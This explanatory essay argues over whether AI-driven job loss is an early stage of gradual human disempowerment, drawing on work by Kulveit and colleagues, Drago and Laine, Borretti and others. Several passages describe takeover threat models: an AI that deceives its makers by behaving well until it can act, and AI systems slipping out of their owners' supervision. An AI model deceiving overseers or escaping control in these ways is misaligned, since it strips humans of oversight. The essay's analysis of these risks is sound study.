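# Job loss as an early stage of human disempowerment: the argument linking labor concerns to catastrophic AI risk

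## Two worries about AI and the argument that joins them

The public has two main worries about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI may take over paid jobs faster than people can find new ones. The second is that AI may one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers call this second danger catastrophic risk, and they call the field that tries to reduce it AI safety. Some advocates argue that the two worries are about a single process. In their view, people who lose their place in the economy also lose the influence it gave them over employers and governments, and a humanity without that influence is already partway to losing control of its future. The argument also gives labor unions and people worried about catastrophic risk a reason to work together.

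Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut confused the two worries while chairing a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. The main witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened by calling "the displacement of millions of workers" perhaps his biggest nightmare. He later quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

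The sentence comes from Sam Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which does not mention jobs. He wrote it in 2015, before OpenAI existed, according to a linkpost of his 2015 blog posts on the forum LessWrong. Altman was worried about a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands.

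At the hearing, though, Altman answered the question about jobs without correcting the senator. He expected a significant impact but said nobody could predict what form it would take. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool that was good at "doing tasks, not jobs." He said it would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and that governments would have to do most of the work of softening the change. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who was also testifying, disagreed. He said that new technologies had always led to new professions, but that this time would be different. In the long run, he said, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind, would replace a large fraction of human jobs, though nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred. Marcus added that he did not think employment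 was Altman's worst fear, "and he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal gave Altman the chance to reply. Altman did not mention extinction but said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," which could happen in many ways.

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone recalls that Senator Blumenthal's question was widely mocked on Twitter. She finds the mockery reasonable, but asks whether the two threats are really so far apart. Her post misdates the exchange to July 2023, perhaps because Blumenthal chaired another AI hearing that month. At that later hearing, he listed the two dangers separately. According to the transcript his office published with *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said that "the dangers are not just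 extinction, but the loss of jobs," which leaves open whether one leads to the other.

### Work, income and leverage

Job displacement means that people lose paid work, or never get hired, because AI or other machines do the tasks. An insurer that hands routine claims to software and stops recruiting junior clerks displaces workers without dismissing anyone. Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs matters here because software can take over much of a job without eliminating it. That counts as displacement only if someone goes without the work and pay as a result.

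The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. If a country earns $100 and $60 of it goes to wages and benefits, the labor share is 60%. Statisticians measure it in more than one way and get different results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use a figure of around 60% of US gross domestic product and stress how stable it has been for over a century. The US government's statisticians divide pay by output in the nonfarm business sector alone and get a lower figure, which has been falling. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series fell a further 0.7% in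 the third quarter.

The labor share can fall for reasons other than displacement by AI. The news site GDN Online attributes the decades-long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with automation and "potentially" AI as more recent causes. The share can also fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster.

Economic leverage is the power people have over employers and governments because these institutions need their work, taxes and spending. People use it when they boycott a company or go on strike. Much of it also works without organized action. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed. A rentier state, by contrast, lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people's work, so in theory it has less reason to listen to them. Widespread job loss threatens all these forms of leverage together,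 because most people rely on wages to pay taxes and buy things.

Labor scholars divide workers' power into finer categories. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) traces the two basic ones, structural and associational power, to the sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver. Structural power comes from workers' place in production, from being able to stop it or being hard to replace. Assembly lines gave it to individual factory workers, who could interrupt a whole plant's output with little effort. A worker with rare skills also has it when unemployment is low, because she can leave for another job and her employer will pay to keep her. Associational power comes from being organized in unions, parties and other bodies. TÜMTİS, a small Turkish transport union, drew on it when two global union federations backed its fight with the delivery companies UPS and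 DHL for better wages and conditions. The German foundation FES offers this framework to workers as a practical tool.

Workers have structural power even when they are not organized, but they have to build and maintain associational power. Schmalz and colleagues argue that organization can make up for a weak position in production but cannot fully replace a strong one. They link the decline of American and most European unions since the 1970s to a loss of structural power, as plants relocated and mass unemployment made workers easier to replace. Between 1980 and 2000, the unionized share of the workforce fell from 20.9% to 11.9% in the United States and from 18.3% to 7% in France. If AI made workers easy to replace in most occupations, a union might keep its members and strike fund for years and still be unable to put pressure on employers by striking.

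Schmalz and colleagues add institutional power, which rests on legal rights and established procedures, and societal power, which rests on alliances and on winning public arguments. Labor can fall back on legal rights even when its structural and associational power has weakened. It is less clear how long those rights would last after labor lost the leverage that won them.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

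Sudden loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems quickly escape or overpower human control. Altman's post describes a version involving what most writers now call a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. He argues that such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because resources that people are using could help it achieve most goals, and a goal like self-preservation might be easier to achieve with no people around. In the version that AI safety researchers discuss most, the system deceives its makers by behaving well for a while, then acts abruptly to secure an advantage nobody can reverse. This scenario doesn't depend on the state of the job market and could happen even if everyone had work.

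Kulveit and colleagues call the alternative gradual disempowerment. Humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any rebellion or leap in ability. Companies and governments hand over more and more functions because AI performs them better or more cheaply, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. Paid work is one area where this would happen, along with government decisions, art and even companionship.

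The distinction between the two is not sharp. Altman warned that things could get out of control very quickly, but added in brackets that the change might be more gradual and that "we may barely perceive it happening."

Gradual disempowerment is less obviously catastrophic than a sudden takeover that ends in extinction, because people might live through it, and some might live well. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form relative disempowerment. People keep considerable wealth and draw an income from capital or the state, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could also end in extinction, though later than a sudden takeover would.

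Some people put even the milder form of disempowerment in the same class as extinction because it would be permanent. People have lived under terrible governments and economies before, but those systems still ran on human labor and eventually broke down if they failed to meet basic human needs. Systems that ran on AI would not face that limit, so people who had lost their influence would have no obvious way to get it back. Someone could accept all of this and still object to classing a comfortable but powerless humanity with an extinct one. The answer depends on how much one thinks it matters that people steer their own future, beyond how well they live.

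### The linking argument and the disputes about it

According to the argument linking the two worries, employers and governments answer to people partly because they need people's work and the taxes and spending that wages pay for. If AI does that work instead, people lose this leverage, and that loss is an early stage of humanity losing power over its own future.

Calling job loss an "early stage" of disempowerment is a stronger claim than saying that mass unemployment and losing control to machines are both bad, which many people would accept. It means that the first contributes to the second, and that requires two steps: people must lose leverage when AI displaces them from work, and that lost leverage must lead to a lasting loss of human power. If Altman's testimony was right, the first step fails, because people who keep finding new and better work also keep their leverage. Marcus accepted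 that AI would eventually replace much human work, but he spoke only of "profound effects on labor" and drew no conclusion there about who would then hold power. The argument also covers only gradual disempowerment, so someone who fears only a sudden takeover could accept all of it without becoming more worried.

Whether the argument is sound, whether unions accept it, and whether joining the two concerns distorts either of them are separate questions. The argument's soundness depends on how much of people's political power comes from their work, and on whether today's job losses show the early part of the process. Union acceptance wouldn't settle that, and a union's joining safety groups to call for AI rules is only weak evidence that it accepts the argument, since it may support the rules because they would protect its members this year, without believing anything about humanity's fate.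 Joining the concerns could distort the safety concern if a campaign won generous severance pay but left the question of control unresolved, or the labor concern if the campaign used a laid-off clerk merely to illustrate someone else's forecast.

Some writers, including Kulveit and colleagues and, more tentatively, Whittlestone, think the link is real. In their view, the need for human work has helped keep economies and states responsive to people, so everybody would be in danger if that need disappeared. Others in AI safety would keep the two concerns apart. They argue that societies can recover from lost jobs but not from extinction, and that the two problems call for different expertise and remedies. Some in the labor movement see a conflict between workers and owners, in which AI is the newest means of weakening labor. They think the power workers lose passes to particular employers and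 shareholders, whom unions can fight with the methods they already have.

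## The case that job loss leads to human disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, presents the fullest version of the case in six core claims. Markets and governments give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. These institutions respond to people partly because of explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If institutions came to need less human labor and thought, both kinds of influence would shrink. AI systems would also be better than people at pursuing any rewards that institutions already offer for harmful behavior. Problems in one institution would spread to others, because economies, governments and cultures shape one another. If enough institutions drifted away from what people want, people would end up unable to command resources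 or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have because they are needed may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

### How institutions come to need people less

In a rich country almost anyone can buy a cup of coffee, because farmers, shippers and baristas make a living by supplying it. The customer can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, so most of what the economy produces depends on what ordinary people want. If AI took over the work of the farmer, the barista and the customer, all three would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people like them want.

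This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies would have practical reasons to prefer AI besides the pressure from competitors. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing it uses. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes also apply to employees but not to software. Kulveit and colleagues add an effect they call anticipatory disinvestment. When students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they stop paying for training in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives companies another reason to use AI.

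Governments need people to pay taxes, enforce order, fight and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for resources such as taxes and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could end this dependence. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, use machines for surveillance and fighting, and have software draft laws too complicated for most citizens to follow. Under relative disempowerment, elections might continue, crime might fall and public services might improve while voters had less and less influence over the government. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat people as a nuisance or a threat, and its AI would stop protests before they began.

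The argument about culture has less to do with jobs. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, and those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a custom could become. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep an idea in circulation whether or not it was good for people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small early example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the data that companies use to train AI, and models from unrelated companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier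 than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries they live in.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues think people would still lose power even if voters used the state to protect those whose labor is no longer in demand. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer depend on their taxes. The government would gain leverage over citizens as they lost their leverage over it, and it would have its own reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI.

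Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to win friendlier laws and attitudes, which would let them earn more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public opinion. But many governments did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes, despite the industry's wealth and opposition. The example shows that one institution can fail to check another for a long time, but the argument needs more than that. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments had a stake in healthy workers and taxpayers, and that governments in an automated economy would not. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim that the losses speed each other up depend on their claim that governments look after people because they need them.

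### The argument as a chain of premises

The argument from lost jobs to lost control is narrower than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six premises:

1. AI comes to do most paid work more cheaply than people.
2. People's share of income falls, and so does their ability to halt production.
3. Employers and governments have served people partly because they needed them.
4. Votes, laws and ownership do not replace the lost leverage.
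5. Control passes away from humanity as a whole, and not only from workers.
6. The loss is hard to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that institutions serve people because institutions need people, and that disempowerment would be hard to reverse. Their reasons why votes and laws might fail, and why even the rich might lose control, are mostly sketches of what could happen. They argue that people's share of income would fall once AI replaced their labor, but mention only in passing that unions would lose leverage if employers had AI alternatives. They largely assume that AI will be able to do most paid work, and they say much more about why companies would adopt such AI than about whether or when anyone will build it.

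Their main reason for expecting AI to differ from past automation comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI could compete in nearly all mental work, including whatever people would move on to. A commenter on Whittlestone's post doubted this because nobody can list all the mental tasks people might one day do. The commenter noted that reading did not exist 10,000 years ago, nor programming 500 years ago. These examples are a good reason to expect new tasks, but people keep their leverage only if employers still need humans to do them.

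Another objection, based on the economic theory of comparative advantage, is that even if AI were better at everything, people could still earn a living by specializing in the work where its lead was smallest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make people not worth hiring, and those who did find work might earn very little. In that case, comparative advantage would preserve some jobs but not much of the income or leverage that jobs now bring.

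Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how job loss might spread through a large company. It first hires fewer junior staff, because freezing recruitment is easier than firing people. As AI improves, the company needs fewer people at the next level up, and a recession or a bad quarter gives it an occasion for layoffs. Senior managers go last. A few companies end up with no human employees, though Drago and Laine say this is the most speculative part of their account. They acknowledge that regulation, unions, costs and skeptical managers could all slow the process, and they expect physical jobs to last longer because robotics is behind. If they are right about the order, unions would find the early losses hard to fight, because people who were never hired cannot strike.

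### Wages can rise while leverage falls

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year with a labor share of 60%, and AI then quadruples output while the labor share drops to 20%. To show the effect on government, suppose also that all income is taxed at a flat 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Labor share | 60% | 20% |
| Wages | 60 | 80 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 320 |
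| Tax revenue | 30 | 120 |
| Tax revenue that comes from wages | 18 | 24 |

Total wages have risen by a third, even though labor's share of output has fallen by two thirds, from 60% to 20%. Total wages equal output times labor's share, so they rise whenever output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks by. Because output grew fourfold, the share would have had to fall below 15% before workers earned less in total than they used to. Total wages can rise even if many workers lose their jobs. If half had lost theirs, the rest would earn, on average, well over twice as much as before.

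The government now depends less on workers. They pay a third more tax than before, but that tax makes up a fifth of government revenue instead of three fifths. The government therefore has less to fear from a population that cannot or will not work.

Workers would also find it harder to compete for anything whose supply cannot grow, such as land. If the price of land rose in step with total income, it would quadruple, and wages of 80 would buy only a third as much land as wages of 60 did before. Rent might take most of people's pay even as phones and films became cheaper. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute even during an economic boom.

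Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Drago and Laine draw on the same line of work and mention another scenario, in which some tasks remain hard to automate and wages fall sharply but later recover. They also quote a guess by Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, that there is roughly a one in three chance of wages dropping below subsistence level before 2045. These are models and guesses, and the results depend heavily on how much work AI cannot do. A few years of rising pay would not refute the argument, because wages could still collapse later, but it would not support the argument either, because wages would also rise if AI were simply making everyone better off.

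The labor share is a better guide to workers' leverage than wages are, but it is still rough, because it measures what workers earn, while the force of a strike depends on how much output it stops. Suppose dock workers in the richer economy earn only 1 of the 400 units, but half of all output passes through their port. Their strike could hold up 200 units. A strike by workers who together earn 40 units, but whose work nobody needs urgently, might hold up little beyond their own work. If AI then learned to run the port, labor would lose a great deal of leverage, but the labor share would barely change.

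Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, uses this difference to argue that people could lose their power even if everyone had a job. He starts from Alex Imas's prediction that workers will move into jobs where customers pay partly for the human presence, such as therapy, personal cooking and craft brewing. Borretti grants that these jobs might be more pleasant than factory work and might pay better. But he writes that if every podcaster in the world went on strike, nothing would happen. The podcaster example favors his argument, because Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers. A nurses' strike can close hospital wards, and a childcare strike keeps parents at home, though the childcare strike would hurt the economy only if employers still needed those parents.

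By Borretti's argument, rich countries should have become more authoritarian as they moved from factory work to services over the past few decades, but he acknowledges that they became less so. He replies that the physical part of the economy stays vital however few people work in it. About 80% of the French economy is services, yet strikes in the rest can still paralyze the country. In his view, office workers benefit from the power of truck drivers and dock workers. He admits that he doesn't much like this reply, because it is hard to prove wrong. A democracy could look healthy until AI replaced the last people doing vital physical work, and only then collapse.

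The reply also weakens the idea that today's office job losses are an early stage of disempowerment. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers first. If Borretti is right about where leverage lies, a country could lose most of its office jobs while its workers kept most of their power to strike, as long as it still needed people to drive trucks. Office workers would lose pay and bargaining power, but the large loss of political leverage would come later, perhaps suddenly.

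### Why employers and governments have served people

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organizations look after ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organization's power by voting or revolting. The first reason applies to employers as well as to states that depend on taxes. Silicon Valley companies have offered free meals and laundry because skilled programmers could easily leave for a competitor. On this view, much of what people think of as good government or good management happens because the organization benefits from it.

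The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to face the same temptation to neglect their people, though they accept that Norway escaped it. They expect the temptation to be stronger with AI than with oil, because AI will not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs. For example, parents might always want human teachers, but a government that no longer needed trained workers would lose its economic reason to pay for schools.

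Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if rich countries' budgets began to depend on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia's depends on oil. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Like the labor share, this measure would show only how much a government depends on its people, not whether it had begun to treat them worse.

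How much this matters depends on how far self-interest explains why states treat people well. Drago and Laine list two other reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political change that followed the Enlightenment, and wealth and technology, since poorer societies could not afford to help many people. AI would make societies richer, and they think its effect on moral ideas would be complicated. So of their three reasons, only self-interest clearly weakens when people's work loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that governments' dependence on people creates most of the alignment between governments and the governed. They support this with examples, such as mass schooling and the spread of political rights, but don't measure the effect of dependence against other explanations. If dependence explains only a small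 part of how governments behave, people could lose their jobs and keep most of their rights.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, makes the historical claim more cautiously, as a hypothesis that industrialization gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organize and strike, while governments came to rely on mass taxation and on people's willingness to sacrifice in war. The post concedes that there is no single accepted theory of which of these developments caused democracy.

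Borretti tries to say exactly what gives a group power. He defines an empowered group as one with a say in the political order, and writes the conditions as a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

To hold power, a group needs the ability to act together and either the means to fight or work that others depend on. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and mostly illiterate, so they could not use their leverage. Soviet citizens were educated and did all the work, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organizing. Modern voters rarely threaten violence, so in Borretti's view their power comes from doing the work and being able to coordinate. Advanced AI could take away all three at once by doing the work, fighting with drones and assigning the equivalent of a skilled intelligence analyst to watch each person.

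The formula is too simple, as Borretti partly admits when he mentions priests, who have held power without fighting or working. Retired people are a harder case for him because they have no labor to withdraw, yet he describes them as the most powerful group in every Western country. He uses them to illustrate how he thinks his argument is most likely to fail, which is that institutions continue because everyone with influence wants to avoid chaos. A defender of the argument could say that pensioners are protected by a democracy that other people's work sustains. Their power shows that a person can have influence without a job, but not that a whole population could.

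Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has made much the same claim about democracy. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that its balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value," and that things become "kind of scary" without it. He also predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had since toned this down and was calling AI a multiplier of output rather than a destroyer of jobs. Slower job loss would delay the danger but would not affect his reasoning about leverage. *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, by Bharat Ramamurti, quotes an article by the journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes a growing fear in Silicon Valley that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage as AI automates their jobs.

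### Income, votes and ownership without work

Whittlestone distinguishes between income and power, which many proposals for dealing with job loss fail to do. A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would give people without jobs money to live on in the existing system. It would leave open how people could have power in a society where they don't have jobs. Someone who received $3,000 a month could pay the rent, but if the government cut the payment to $2,000, she would have no work to withhold in protest.

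Her version of the argument follows Kulveit and colleagues on the economy. At the extreme, people become so irrelevant that they have very little control over the resources they need to survive. She says this assumes, among other things, that AI becomes better than people at most mental tasks, that businesses automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people fail to keep high-level control over AI in the economy. She calls these assumptions debatable but reasonable given current trends.

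Whittlestone focuses on power instead of income, which leads her to different remedies. She suggests considering whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure so that humanity as a whole retains the power that comes with them. A law requiring people to run the electricity grid would save few jobs, but it might do more to preserve human control than a law protecting the jobs of a million clerks. She also calls for ways of organizing society that tie power less closely to work, though she says she does not know what they would look like.

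The most important objection to Whittlestone's point is that people living on a basic income would still have the vote, and could use it against a government that cut their payments. None of these writers refutes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting could become a formality if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. A government that needed its citizens less would also lose less by taking away their rights. Borretti thinks a democracy that did not need its voters might survive, but only through inertia, which he considers fragile. Still, many fragile arrangements last a long time, and a government's leaders might keep holding honest elections because they believed in them.

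Ownership could also replace some of the lost leverage. If everyone held a large stake in AI companies, people would have an income that didn't depend on a government's goodwill. Drago and Laine doubt this will happen, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from a deliberate political choice. They also argue that AI would make existing wealth more powerful. Today a rich investor struggles to find and keep talented people, who are rare and often care about things other than money, but an investor with enough computers could run many copies of a brilliant AI researcher. People who started with little would then have almost no way to catch up through talent or hard work.

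Even people who own capital might not stay powerful. Kulveit and colleagues mention Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. In that case, though, the power went to other people rather than to AI.

### From workers to humanity

The step from workers losing power to humanity losing it is the least developed part of the case. Drago and Laine describe a world in which AI companies, states and wealthy people take most of the gains, and they expect these groups to remain under human control "at least for a while." They say that humanity could go extinct in the absolute worst case, but most of their argument is about a small group of people holding power over everyone else. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats AI disempowering humanity and ordinary citizens losing their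 influence to a wealthy few as separate risks. Someone could accept the argument up to this point and conclude that the result would be an oligarchy, which would be a disaster for most people but would still leave some humans in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners might lose control too, because AI systems would do too much work, too quickly and in too complicated a way, for anyone to supervise properly. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind those who didn't, so competition would push them all to give up control. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves, running businesses whose profits no person directed. Borretti similarly predicts, in a single sentence, that powerful AI would eventually replace the few people who gave it orders. Both accounts assume that AI is hard to supervise or doesn't reliably do what its owners want, as well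 as being good at people's jobs. The argument therefore relies partly on the usual worries about AI safety. If owners could direct their AI systems reliably, and didn't hand over too many decisions, mass job loss would leave them in control.

The claim that the loss would be hard to reverse is stronger, provided the earlier steps have already happened. People who no longer had the skills to run a power station or an army could not easily take those jobs back. Laws limiting AI would cost companies money and give them a reason to evade the rules, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. Countries that held back on AI to protect their people might also fall behind countries that did not, leaving the strongest economies in those where people had the least say.

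None of this shows that the process is hard to stop early on, while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but they believe it is still possible to intervene. Drago and Laine also say disempowerment is not inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually to give individuals control of their own AI systems.

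To get better warning signs, Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of gross domestic product separately from the shares of labor and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. A falling labor share can show that workers are losing ground to the owners of machines, and these measures might show whether the owners are losing ground too.

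## The dispute within AI safety over using the argument

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether to campaign on job loss. Some think it could win them far more allies than warnings about extinction have. Others think it would tie their cause to a different problem that needs different solutions. Much of the dispute is about tactics, so people who agree on whether the linking argument is true can still disagree about whether to use it.

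### Job loss as a route to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) make the most radical proposal in *Automation and its Discontents*. They look for a way to secure a lasting international ban on frontier AI research (work on systems more powerful than today's best) and conclude that angry workers could bring it about.

They are responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), who in *AI Survival Stories* divide the ways humanity could survive AI into four types. Very powerful AI might prove too hard to build, or humanity might ban the research that leads to it. If someone did build it, its goals might happen to leave people alive, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would be difficult because the whole world would have to agree to it, while each country and company would gain by continuing the research. An AI accident might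 change that, so they suggest that campaigners prepare to use one to push for a ban. They add that safety work could backfire by preventing small accidents that would have alarmed the public.

Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban needs a shock, but they doubt that accidents would provide the right one. If a system killed a few people, its makers could call it a glitch and promise to fix it. An accident too serious to explain away might be impossible to recover from. There might also be no warning, because a deceptive system would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They also think it would be hard to justify making deadly accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come.

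They expect job loss to be more dependable. AI will probably cause a lot of it, or at least give people good reason to expect it, and a company can't pass off mass layoffs as a software bug. Job loss would also give unions their own reason to oppose AI, along with small businesses and even employers' organizations that feared AI would ruin them.

Sterri and Skjelbred describe a scenario that starts when AI replaces people faster than they can find other work. Some workers are between jobs for a few months, while others find that their skills are obsolete and need long retraining. Some don't retrain because they expect AI to be doing the new job by the time they qualify, which Sterri and Skjelbred call anticipatory helplessness. The two expect widespread anger, as among the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. Campaigners would then turn the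 anger into a demand to stop AI development, and labor movements would press it on governments in many countries at once.

Sterri and Skjelbred think this could work only if the job losses came quickly. In a slow transition, new kinds of work would employ many of the displaced workers, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. A worker who lost her job while most people kept theirs might blame herself for not learning new skills. Sudden, widespread layoffs would make it obvious that workers everywhere had the same problem.

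So they suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to support policies that speed up automation and oppose policies that cushion it, such as labor protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income transfers like a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

None of this depends on the linking argument. Workers would only have to be angry enough about their jobs to demand a halt to AI, and the halt would protect humanity as a side effect.

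If the linking argument is true, the strategy becomes harder to carry out. People who have lost their jobs cannot strike, so mass layoffs would weaken the people the strategy relies on to force governments to act. Those laid off could still vote and protest, and people who still had jobs could strike on their behalf, but the campaign would have to succeed before layoffs took away too much of workers' leverage.

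It is also unclear why displaced workers would ask for this ban. If software has replaced an insurance clerk, stopping research on its successors would not bring her job back. She would gain more from limits on how insurers use the software, or from the income support that Sterri and Skjelbred suggest opposing. A research ban would mostly help people who still have jobs and expect to lose them.

### Whether the strategy survives its objections

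Sterri and Skjelbred raise several serious objections to the strategy themselves. The most obvious is that it lets workers suffer, or makes them suffer more, to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but respond that people generally accept companies replacing workers with machines, provided the companies give proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

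This reply fails, because the aim of the strategy is to stop AI from advancing. Workers would suffer from automation and then lose much of the long-run benefit that was supposed to justify it. A company that automates also doesn't need its former employees to suffer, whereas the strategy would fail if they all found better jobs the next day. Sterri and Skjelbred are more convincing when they say that using layoffs is less bad than letting accidents kill people, but Cappelen and colleagues say in a December 2025 reply that they would neither cause nor allow accidents, only work harder to get a ban after one had happened.

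A second objection is that mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely. Some skilled people who lost their jobs might be willing to use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban. Unstable countries might stumble into a nuclear war or release an engineered pathogen that causes a pandemic.

Sterri and Skjelbred reply that slowing automation would be worse. They doubt that anyone could build a coalition for a slowdown before workers felt threatened. Even if a government banned the use of AI, companies could keep developing it in private while investors waited for the ban to end. Much more powerful systems would then arrive all at once, and unemployment would jump.

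They are right that research would continue under a ban on using AI. But this does not justify opposing a basic income, which would support people without work while letting companies use AI as they liked. The reply also treats a sudden jump in unemployment as a danger, even though the strategy depends on one.

Sterri and Skjelbred also think campaigners could find the right amount of disruption, enough to alarm workers without bringing down democracy. As evidence, they point out that businesses had been slow to adopt AI up to 2025, which left plenty of room to speed up adoption. That may show that a little more automation would have been safe at the time, but not that anyone could stop a fast-moving economic crisis at the right moment. They also treat the AI safety community as something close to a single agent that follows the plan, and even that agent would not control companies' hiring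 or how angry voters became.

The strategy would also fail if people found out about it. Some safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others organized the workers it hurt, and those workers would be unlikely to trust the organizers if they knew the whole plan. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the plan could stay secret, but that seems unlikely because they published it in an open-access journal. Campaigners who had nothing to do with the plan might also come under suspicion.

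The last objection they address is that dangerous AI might arrive before mass layoffs do, because deploying a system across the economy can take longer than building it. They reply that AI costs so much to develop that investors will want profitable products along the way, so automation should come first. This is partly right. Companies do need to persuade investors, but they can do so with products that help employees work faster or with promises about the next model, neither of which requires millions of layoffs. A company could also build a dangerous system and use it internally before selling it to anyone.

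Cappelen and colleagues also object that they know of no good historical example of a government permanently banning automation throughout an industry because of labor unrest. The Luddites lost, and unrest has usually only delayed automation. The closest exception they mention is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline under a law that grew out of worries about automation. Banning self-service gas in one state is much easier than stopping AI research everywhere, since other states gain little by refusing to go along.

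Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in another. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could carry on and gain a large lead in economic growth. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers in countries where automation came later to anticipate it and join the unrest. Cappelen and colleagues have the better case on this point. Some workers might join, but their governments would still have more to gain from AI, and American workers have little influence over China.

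They also worry that fast automation would make AI harder to remove, because businesses would come to rely on it. That is less damaging, since a ban on new research could leave existing systems in place. But companies that relied on AI would have a strong reason to lobby for better versions.

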